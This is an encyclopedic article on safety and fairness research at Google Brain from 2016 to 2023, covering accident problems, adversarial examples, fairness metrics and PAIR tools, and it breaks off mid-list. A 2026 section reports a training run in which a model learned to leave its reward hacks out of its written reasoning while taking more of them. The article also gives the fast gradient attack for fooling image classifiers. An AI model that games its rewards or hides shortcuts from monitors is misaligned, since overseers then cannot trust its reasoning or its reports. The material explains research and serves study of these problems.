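# Safety and fairness research at Google Brain, 2016 to 2023

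## What Google Brain was and where its safety and fairness teams sat

Google Brain was Google's deep learning research team from 2011 until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large web of adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes using examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The team published on speech, translation, robotics and medical imaging, among other subjects. From 2016, some of its researchers also studied how such systems fail and whom the failures harm.

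### Origins and reputation

According to the online chronology *Timeline of Google Brain*, the project began informally in early 2011, when the Google engineer Jeff Dean ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, in an office kitchen. Ng mentioned Project Marvin, an internal experiment with neural networks. Dean joined in his "20 percent time", the part of the week Google let engineers spend on side projects. He soon brought in a colleague, Greg Corrado, and Ng invited a graduate student, Quoc Le.

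The first result to reach the newspapers, in June 2012, was a network that learned to pick out cats from unlabeled images. The researchers used 16,000 processors to build the network, which had more than a billion connections, and trained it on still images from 10 million YouTube videos (Taipei Times, 2012).

Brain's later work reached far more people. In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, the team's software for building neural networks, for anyone to use. The following year Brain and Google Translate staff replaced Google's entire translation system with a learned one. Dean (2017) reported in *The Google Brain Team* that the new system closed up to 85% of the gap between the old system and human translators for some language pairs. In 2017 Google researchers, several of them from Brain, published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models.

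The team was also growing fast. It had 27 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences in 2016. Google (2018) counted more than 60 at the same conferences in 2017, and 140 papers overall that year. Brain's researchers mostly chose their own subjects. In a 2017 mission statement, Google described their "freedom to set their own research agendas" and contrasted this with the closer ties to products elsewhere in the company. That freedom helps explain why safety and fairness work at Brain tended to develop around particular people.

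### How Brain differed from DeepMind

DeepMind was a separate company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. By 2018 both companies belonged to the holding company Alphabet, but DeepMind had its own management and research programme.

Catherine Olsson, then a research software engineer at Brain, compared it with DeepMind in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview about careers in AI safety. She said that DeepMind aimed to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities instead of skill at one task, and that Brain did not. By her account, Brain did basic research across the whole range of machine learning applications. Some of that research ended up in products such as Translate, but Brain was not a product team.

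Olsson worked in only one part of Brain, Ian Goodfellow's team, which studied attempts to fool machine learning models. But Brain's publications, which range from retinal scans to music, support the description. Brain's own mission statement was a little grander, and listed its first aim as "to make machines intelligent". The contrast with DeepMind seems to be one of emphasis. DeepMind concentrated on general-purpose agents, which are programs that act in an environment to reach a goal, while Brain spread its effort more widely.

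DeepMind also had safety researchers. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built small simulated worlds for testing whether an agent behaves safely. Each world had a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured whether the agent had done what its designers intended. In September 2018 the group started a safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced on the LessWrong forum in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

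The two staffs were separate but worked on some of the same problems. DeepMind's simulated worlds tested for side effects, unsafe exploration and changes of environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed all three as open problems a year earlier. Half of its authors were at Brain, and Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind were among the people thanked for detailed feedback.

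### The organisation in 2020

The units that matter for safety and fairness sat inside one another, roughly as follows:

- Google Research, the division that Jeff Dean headed
  - Google Brain, the deep learning team that Dean had co-founded
    - PAIR (People + AI Research), an initiative on how people build and use AI
    - the Ethical AI team, about a dozen people under Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru

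Mitchell and Gebru both reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Brain researcher. Bengio oversaw hundreds of people in Ethical AI and other research groups, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. In November 2020, Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). Kacholia was a vice president of engineering at Google Research, and Dean was the division's senior vice president (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

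*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes Dean as Gebru's "boss's boss" in late 2018, so only one manager stood between them. Two years later there were at least two, Bengio and Kacholia.

Two Brain researchers started PAIR in July 2017, and 9to5Google described it at launch as part of Brain, with 12 full-time staff. Its place in Brain was less clear after that, since it was also meant to serve the whole company and worked with product groups well outside Brain.

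The Ethical AI team began less officially. Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and spent months trying to interest product teams in fairness. In 2017 two colleagues asked Mitchell to become their manager, and the three of them became the team. Alex Hanna, a later member, told Bloomberg that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google was feeling "particularly magnanimous". Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Mitchell and Gebru then got permission to hire social scientists as well as computer scientists. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that in one round of hiring they read 300 applications by hand and took two people.

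Simonite called Brain "home to" this team, and Fortune (2021) placed it within the "Google Brain artificial intelligence division". Consistent with this, Gebru had a desk in a Brain building and wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Brain. Bloomberg wrote that the Google Research division "encompassed" the team, which agrees with the other accounts because Brain was itself part of Google Research.

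Still, the Ethical AI team was only loosely attached to Brain. Simonite found it more independent than the handful of others working on responsible AI at Google, some in the research division and some in global affairs, which had closer ties to business priorities. In February 2021, Google placed the team's remaining members under another executive, Marian Croak, without moving the rest of Brain. Ethical AI is best described as a team that reported through Brain from 2017 until early 2021 but had largely its own staff and research questions.

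### Which work counts as Brain's

Many Brain papers are difficult to credit to Brain alone because they had coauthors from elsewhere. By the team's own count, a third of its 2017 papers did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a typical case, had three authors from Brain (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané) and three from Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI.

A workable rule is to count a paper as Brain's if at least one author belonged to Brain at the time or if Brain listed the paper among its own results, and to name outside partners that did a large share of the work. *Concrete Problems* meets both conditions, since it had Brain authors and Dean included it in the team's review of 2016. So does a paper from the same year on equality of opportunity, the requirement that people who merit a favourable decision receive it at the same rate in each group. Papers from the Ethical AI team count while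 the team sat inside Brain. DeepMind's safety papers count only if they had a Brain author. The rule is generous to Brain and overstates its share of the credit for work done with other institutions.

### Some machine learning terms

A *classifier* is a model that sorts its inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 and then compare it with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, an email that scores 0.9 goes to the junk folder and one that scores 0.7 reaches the inbox. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* notes that a person chooses the threshold and that it is not learned in training. Raising it lets more spam through but sends fewer real messages to the junk folder. When a classifier is used to decide who gets a loan, the choice of threshold becomes a question of fairness.

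*Training data* are the examples from which a model learns. For example, a phone's photo app learns to find pictures of someone's grandmother from photos in which the owner has tagged her. If she wears a hat in all of them, the app may fail to find her without it.

*Loss* is a number for how wrong a model's answer is, and the *gradient* shows how to make it smaller. Think of someone adjusting a shower. The loss is the gap between the water's temperature and the one they want; the gradient is the direction in which that gap changes, and how sharply, as they turn the tap. A neural network has millions of taps, its adjustable numbers or *weights*. Training first runs examples through the network and measures the loss, then works backwards to find the gradient for every weight, and changes each one a little:

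$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the loss go down. The same calculus works on the input. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can leave the weights alone and change the pixels so that the loss goes up.

In *reinforcement learning* a program learns by trying actions, receiving a number called the *reward*, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of it, much as a player learns a video game by watching the score. Most tasks, unlike games, have no built-in score. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI, gave Wiblin and Harris the example of a simulated one-legged robot that OpenAI's safety team wanted to do a backflip. Writing a formula for a good backflip was tricky. It worked better to show people two attempts side by side, a few hundred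 times, and let the system learn from their choices what they wanted.

A *large language model* is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict words. Phone keyboards that suggest the next word do the same thing on a smaller scale. In 2020 the best-known example was OpenAI's GPT-3, and Google was already using its own model, BERT, to help produce search results.

### Three sources of harm

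A front door that unlocks when it recognises a resident's face could do harm in several ways. Its makers might build it badly, for example by training it only on photographs taken in daylight, so that it locks people out at night, or by rewarding it for opening quickly, so that it learns to open for almost anyone. A burglar might hold up a printed pattern that the system misidentifies as the owner's face. Or the door might work well for light-skinned residents but fail to open for dark-skinned ones, even though its average accuracy looks acceptable.

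Each failure needs a different kind of test. Engineers can find bad design by trying the lock in conditions they had not planned for. To judge its defences, they need a threat model, which is a description of what the burglar wants, knows and can change. To find unequal treatment, someone has to measure the error rate separately for each group of residents.

Amodei and colleagues made much the same distinctions in 2016. They used "accident" only for unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and listed fairness and security as related problems outside their subject. They also separated security problems, such as a criminal tricking a face recognition system, from abuse, such as a criminal training a system to break into websites. Goodfellow's team at Brain worked on security.

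The boundaries are useful, but some problems cross them. Olsson saw the ease of fooling image classifiers as evidence that they had not learned the concepts people hoped they had, so the weakness an attacker exploits is also a failure of training. Bad training data can also cause unequal treatment. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. As Simonite recounts, the services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women, apparently because the photographs used to train such systems contained too many men and too many white people.

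In Brain's review of 2016, Dean put the two subjects under a single heading, "AI Safety and Fairness", and added the privacy of training data as a further part of safety. The people involved had different worries. After a large AI conference in 2016 where she had counted six other Black people among 8,500 attendees, Gebru wrote that she was concerned about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community" rather than machines taking over the world. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with how machines behaved, including more powerful future ones, but they too thought talk of superintelligence tended to be imprecise, and they preferred problems that researchers could test on existing systems.

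### Timeline

- **2011:** Ng, Dean and Corrado start the project that becomes Google Brain.
- **2016:** Brain researchers and outside partners publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the paper on equality of opportunity. Mitchell joins Google.
- **July 2017:** Two Brain researchers launch PAIR.
- **Late 2017:** Mitchell forms the Ethical AI team.
- **September 2018:** Gebru joins Google as the team's co-lead.
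- **January 2019:** Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduce model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses, limits and test results for different groups.
- **December 2020 to February 2021:** Gebru leaves Google, in what she calls a firing and Google calls a resignation. Google then fires Mitchell and moves the team under Croak.
- **April 2023:** Google merges Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. The Responsible AI teams, which stay behind in Google Research, follow in 2024.

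## Accidents and adversarial examples

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, when most public debate about dangerous AI concerned imagined future machines. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called that debate "very hypothetical and speculative" and argued that researchers should ground their concerns in real machine learning. *Concrete Problems* tried to do this using the example of a robot that cleans an office.

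### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended harm from poor design, and sorted them by where the design went wrong. A designer might write down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. A designer might know the right objective but find it impractical to check often whether the system is meeting it. Or the objective might be right but the system might still learn badly, for instance because it had too little training data or the data were badly chosen.

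| Where the design went wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Right objective, too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot keep asking people what they have lost |
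| Right objective, poor learning | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Right objective, poor learning | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Researchers had already written a good deal about exploration and distributional shift but less about side effects and reward hacking, for which the authors offered preliminary ideas. The authors expected all five problems to matter more as machines acted with less supervision. A speech system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, but a machine that runs an industrial process can do damage that nobody is in a position to correct.

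### Side effects and the heavy box

If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in its path, it will probably break the vase, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls, sockets and furniture, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues looked instead for a general penalty for side effects. They thought one might exist because side effects are similar across jobs. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

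The simplest candidate is a penalty on change itself. Let $s_0$ be the state of the room at the start, $s_t$ its state now, and $d$ some measure of the distance between two states. The robot then tries to maximise

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda \, d(s_t, s_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily change counts. The trouble is that this penalty covers every change, whoever made it. If a colleague comes in and puts a coffee cup on a desk, the room has moved away from $s_0$ and the robot's score falls. The robot can recover the points by taking the cup away, or avoid losing them by keeping the colleague out. It would end up working against everyone else in the office.

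A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still the whole time:

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda \, d(s_t, s_t^{\text{null}})$$

$s_t^{\text{null}}$ is the state of the room in that imagined case. The cup appears in both versions of the room because the colleague would have brought it anyway, so the robot is penalized only for the broken vase, which appears in just one.

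Comparing the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing works only if doing nothing is harmless. If the robot is carrying a heavy box and "doing nothing" means its motors stop, the box falls, perhaps on someone's foot. The robot would then receive no penalty for causing the same damage itself. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested replacing the motionless robot in the comparison with one that follows a routine known to be safe, if inefficient, and improving from there. That helps where someone already has such a routine.

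The measure of distance is also hard to choose. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description of the room includes the position of the blades, and as no change if it includes only that the fan is on.

Another approach would limit what the robot *could* do, for example by discouraging it from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. A measure called empowerment captures, in bits, how precisely an agent can control what happens next, but precision is a poor guide to harm. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. A robot penalized for empowerment might also smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

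### Leaving superintelligence out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that talk of superintelligence was imprecise and unnecessary, since an ordinary robot could illustrate the problem well enough. This was an argument about how to do research and did not imply that powerful systems would be safe. Olah described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

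The paper partly acknowledged a weakness in this approach. An agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, so experiments on 2016 systems could show only mild versions of the problem.

Two of the three Brain authors left for OpenAI, Amodei within weeks of publication and Olah later. Some of the best-known work on these problems then came from other laboratories, including DeepMind's simulated worlds and OpenAI's experiments with human feedback.

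### Reward hacking ten years later

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut such as satisfying a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

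In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum, Cheng (2026) quoted figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the frequency of those features is a fair measure of how common hacks were, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

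The model had learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which was easier than learning to stop taking them. The cleaning robot that covers a mess with something it cannot see through fails in much the same way. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages do not show how often Google's released models cheat. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

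Models from other companies show signs of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is reassuring only to the extent that testers can detect cheating. Google's run shows that a model can mention shortcuts less often while taking more of them.

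### Failures of organisations

Deborah Raji, who also worked on model cards, and Roel Dobbe thought the 2016 list missed much of what goes wrong in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the list's five problems with real cases.

Raji and Dobbe chose self-driving cars as their example for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had put a human operator in the car because test cars are likely to make mistakes, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but "rarely did so". Raji and Dobbe report that the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture".

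They found that an available safeguard also went unused in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car's software did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the software, but had come to rely on the automation and was not ready to act.

Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, a system meant to advise cancer doctors. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it drew on medical guidelines and published studies. A trial of a new drug with 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, then changed how doctors treated some lung cancers, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool with actual patients. This case supports the 2016 paper more than it undermines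 it, since the designers had used a convenient substitute for an objective they could not easily check.

Raji and Dobbe also objected to badly paid data labelling and to the energy that training consumes. Those are real harms, but they fall outside the 2016 paper's stated scope. The paper covers only accidents that come from the objective, the learning process or other errors in implementing machine learning.

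The Uber crash in Tempe is harder to dismiss because it fits the 2016 description of an accident, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by technical cause and has no category for managers who neglect their own monitoring. Amodei and colleagues worried about machines that humans cannot correct or oversee, whereas a human could have overseen and corrected the car in Tempe. The five problems remain a useful list for machine learning researchers, but a company could make progress on all of them and still run a dangerous test programme.

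### How to fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whereas an accident involves no attacker. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too slight for people to notice. Christian Szegedy, Goodfellow and others found this weakness in neural networks a few years before 2016. They also found that an image designed to cause an error in one network often causes an error in another.

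Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, compared several ways of making such images. The simplest, which they called the fast method, takes one line:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

- $X$ is the original image, stored as numbers from 0 to 255 for the colours of each pixel, and $X^{adv}$ is the altered one.
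- $y_{true}$ is the correct label, such as "washer".
- $J$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- $\nabla_X J$ is the gradient of the loss, taken here with respect to the numbers in the image instead of the network's weights.
- $\text{sign}$ keeps the gradient's direction for each number and throws away the rate of change, leaving +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero).
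- $\epsilon$ is the size of the change.

With $\epsilon = 16$, a colour value of 120 becomes 136 if raising it increases the loss, and 104 if lowering it does.

It may seem wasteful to discard the rates, but the attacker has a limit to work within: no value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Over such short distances the loss changes roughly in a straight line, so the best plan is to move every value by the full amount in whichever direction hurts the classifier. The loss then rises by about

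$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial J}{\partial X_i} \right|$$

where the sum runs over all the values in the image. Each term can be tiny, but a photograph has a great many of them. The whole calculation needs only one backward pass through the network, much like a single step of training.

### The printed photographs

Earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed that the attacker could feed numbers directly into the model, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio wanted to know whether the tiny changes to an image that fool a model would still work after the image was printed and photographed. Kurakin was at Brain, as was Bengio, who later oversaw the Ethical AI team. Goodfellow was at OpenAI at the time.

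They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception, an image classifier. They deliberately took the photographs without carefully controlling the lighting or camera angle. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The results below are for $\epsilon = 16$, a change that people see as slight noise, if at all.

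| Attack | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Accuracy on altered images before printing | Accuracy on photos of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The basic iterative attack repeats the fast method in small steps. The least-likely-class attack also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog is classified as an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog. This attack reduced accuracy to 1% on digital images, but it was the weakest of the three when the images were printed.

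Printing barely weakened the fast attack. With only 102 images, each percentage could be off by nine or ten points, but the gap between 79.8% and 36.4% is much too large to be due to chance. Kurakin and colleagues thought the iterative attacks relied on subtler patterns that a printer and camera easily disturb.

A second test supports that explanation. The researchers used only images on which the attack had already worked on the computer, with the network at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. The fast attack now cut accuracy on the photos to 5.1%. The least-likely-class attack left accuracy at 87.5%, a worse result for the attack than on random images. The patterns that caused the most confident mistakes also seem to have been the most fragile.

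The experiment gave the attacker some advantages. The researchers knew everything about the classifier, and they photographed the pages in normal indoor light with the camera pointing almost straight at them. They also showed that printed images could fool a different classifier, used in a phone app, but they did not measure how often this worked.

### Who would attack this way?

By 2018, researchers had published a large number of papers on defences against small pixel changes, many of them citing security as a motivation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most of these papers studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Four of the five authors, including Goodfellow, were at Brain.

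They argue that real attackers need a change to be invisible only if someone might compare the altered input with the original, which usually nobody will. For example, a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match may want to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen. Viewers can see that something is odd, but they do not mind because the match is free. A defence against invisible changes would do little to stop this.

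Kurakin and colleagues imagined a disguise made of subtle marks on a face, which would leave the person recognisable to other people but not to a machine. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a camera may never see the undisguised face for comparison, so a mask would also work if it looked natural.

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state a full threat model, including which inputs the attacker can supply. An attacker might be limited to changes that nobody can detect, limited to inputs that do not look suspicious, or free to supply anything. The order of moves also matters, because a defender who has seen an attack can train a model to recognise it, but an attacker who knows about the new model can adapt in turn. Researchers had already gone through this cycle with software for detecting adversarial examples, and Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have prevented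 it.

They did not object to studying small changes to inputs for other reasons, such as to understand how networks generalise. They also connected the subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. Reward hacking is another example of this law, in which the system in training finds the weak points of its own objective, much as an attacker searches for the weak points of a classifier.

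Olsson, who worked on Goodfellow's team, defended the toy problem in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, arguing that it sharpens the concepts researchers use. This is compatible with most of what Gilmer and colleagues said, because they were objecting to claims about security. The toy problem also has practical value. An attacker who can submit any picture can submit one with tiny changes, so a classifier must withstand tiny changes to be secure against that attacker, though this is far from enough.

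### The state of the problem in 2026

Even the easy test, robustness to small changes, has proved very hard to pass. Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They argued that large language models have made matters worse because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

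Attacks on image classifiers had clear rules. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Attacks on language models usually aim to make a model produce harmful text despite its safeguards, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers rarely limit what the attacker may type. They often use another language model to score the results, but that model can make mistakes or be fooled. A defence can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, so someone has to assess how useful the model still is.

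In one respect this is the realism that Gilmer and colleagues wanted. Real people try to get round chatbots' safeguards, and they can type whatever they like. But in the process the field has lost its common way of measuring progress. Rando and colleagues argue more convincingly that progress is difficult to measure than that there has been none. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an attack a few months later and sees it fail may not know whether the defence worked or the model changed.

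## Fairness measures, PAIR and model cards

Fairness research at Brain also began with a measurement problem. A lender's model can be accurate on average and still turn down good borrowers from one group more often than from another. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro (2016) proposed a way to measure and correct this disparity. Hardt, then a research scientist on the Brain team, announced the work on Google's research blog. Price was at the University of Texas at Austin and Srebro at TTI Chicago, a computer science institute.

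Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, explained that hiding race or sex from a model fails to prevent discrimination because other facts can stand in for the missing one. For example, a lender that never asks about race may still know an applicant's address and first language.

### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a model approves a loan ($\hat{Y}=1$) or refuses it ($\hat{Y}=0$), and the applicant would repay ($Y=1$) or default ($Y=0$). $G$ is the applicant's group, A or B. The vertical bar means "given that".

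*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

*Equalized odds* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that people who would default do too:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

*Equality of opportunity* drops the condition on people who would default:

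$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=1)$$

Hardt and colleagues thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy it by approving good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. This could happen by accident if the lender had little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups differ in how often they repay. Hardt gave the example of heart failure, which is more common in men than in women. A model that predicted it equally often in both would have to make mistakes.

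### A worked example

In this example, groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 60 would repay and 40 would default. In group B, 30 would repay and 70 would default. The table shows which applicants each of four lenders would approve.

| Lender | Group A: good borrowers / defaulters approved | Group B: good borrowers / defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
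| Flawed | 48 / 4 | 18 / 7 |
| Flawed, with a lower threshold for B | 48 / 4 | 24 / 14 |
| Adjusted to meet equalized odds | 48 / 8 | 24 / 14 |

The perfect lender fails demographic parity, because it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. It meets the other two definitions, since everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does.

The flawed lender approves 80% of the good borrowers in A but only 60% of those in B. Lowering the threshold for B raises the 60% to 80%, which achieves equality of opportunity, but it also increases defaults in B from 7 to 14. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the 2016 paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt assumed that a good loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. On those figures, the change would cost this lender $3,100. It could also hurt the seven extra people who default.

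Equalized odds is harder to achieve. The lender now approves 20% of the defaulters in B but only 10% of those in A. If it cannot judge applicants in B more accurately with the data it has, it must judge those in A less accurately, for example by approving four more defaulters there, which benefits nobody in B.

### Adjusting a finished model

The lender can make these changes without retraining its model, using the model's scores and past cases that record each person's group and outcome. For every threshold, it works out what share of good borrowers in each group would get a loan. It then picks a target share, such as 80%, and finds the threshold that produces it for each group separately. A computer can quickly search for the target that costs the lender least.

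Equalized odds requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, and the same share of defaulters. One threshold per group usually cannot achieve this, so Hardt and colleagues used two. The lender approves everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and holds a lottery for the people in between.

They proved that if the original scores are close to the best possible predictions, the adjusted decisions will be close to the best that any fair model could make. They still recommended trying better data first. Using the method to set a different lending threshold for each race also appears to violate the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race.

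### The credit score case

Hardt and colleagues tried the definitions on FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge credit risk. They used 301,536 scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people.

Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their better loans, which corresponded to an 82% chance of avoiding default. The researchers imagined a lender that makes money on anyone with a chance above 82%, and calculated how much profit it would keep under each rule.

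| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using the same threshold for everyone cost the lender almost nothing, but Black applicants who would have repaid found it much harder to get loans than other applicants who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage, while equality of opportunity removed it and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did.

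The scores were also most accurate for white people, the largest group. Without a fairness rule, a lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, and good borrowers in that group are refused loans because of its mistakes. Under equality of opportunity, those mistakes reduce the lender's profit, so it has a reason to collect better data. This is probably the best argument for the definition, although a lender could also respond by leaving the market.

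The profit figures are illustrative, because default on any account is much more common than default on a particular new loan, which happened only about 2% of the time at a score of 620. The ranking by profit also depends on the population. In the interactive companion, which used two invented groups that were equally likely to repay, demographic parity was slightly more profitable than equality of opportunity.

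### What the statistics cannot settle

All three definitions use only the decision, the outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues showed that this information is not enough to distinguish between different causes of a gap between groups.

The researchers described two lenders. The first uses an applicant's financial record and something like the language spoken at home, which helps only because it reveals the applicant's group. That looks like racial profiling. The second uses income, which directly affects whether people can repay but also differs between groups. Many people would find this more acceptable. The researchers constructed a case in which both lenders' scores have the same statistical relationship to group and repayment, so any test based only on that relationship must give both lenders the same result.

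For this reason they presented their measure as a way to find possible unfairness, not as proof of fairness. They also warned that the recorded outcome may be biased or unreliable. In lending, outcomes are also missing, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a second limit in 2016. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of repayment in every group. If the groups repay at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a score cannot be calibrated in each group and also have equal error rates across groups.

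The last lender in the worked example shows why. It approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. In group A, 48 of the 56 people it approves repay, or 86%. In group B, 24 of 38 do, or 63%. The error rates are equal, but approval is a much weaker sign of repayment in B because more people in B would default. Someone has to judge whether equal error rates or equal repayment rates among approved borrowers matter more for a given decision.

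### PAIR and its tools

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, the Brain researchers who had built the interactive loan page with Hardt, also founded PAIR. In their launch announcement, *PAIR* (2017), they named three groups they wanted to help: engineers, experts in fields such as medicine and farming, and everyday users.

PAIR's first tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, were for engineers checking their training data. Overview summarises each column of a dataset, which makes missing values and uneven distributions easy to see. Dive displays individual examples and lets the user sort them into groups. Google's researchers tried Dive on a well-known set of labelled photographs and found a frog labelled as a cat.

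The What-If Tool, which PAIR released in September 2018, lets users examine a trained model without writing code. For example, a user can change one applicant's income and see whether the decision changes, or find the most similar applicant who received the opposite decision. The user can also adjust the decision threshold for each group, or have the tool find thresholds that meet demographic parity or equality of opportunity. Google reported that one of its teams used the tool to discover that a model was ignoring an entire feature of its data because of a bug, which the team then fixed.

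Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, looks inside the model. Been Kim of Brain developed it with Wattenberg, Viégas and others. Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras:

1. They collect pictures of stripes and some random pictures, run both through the network, and record the activity in one of its layers.
2. They find the direction, $v$, that best separates the activity for stripes from the activity for random pictures. This is the concept activation vector.
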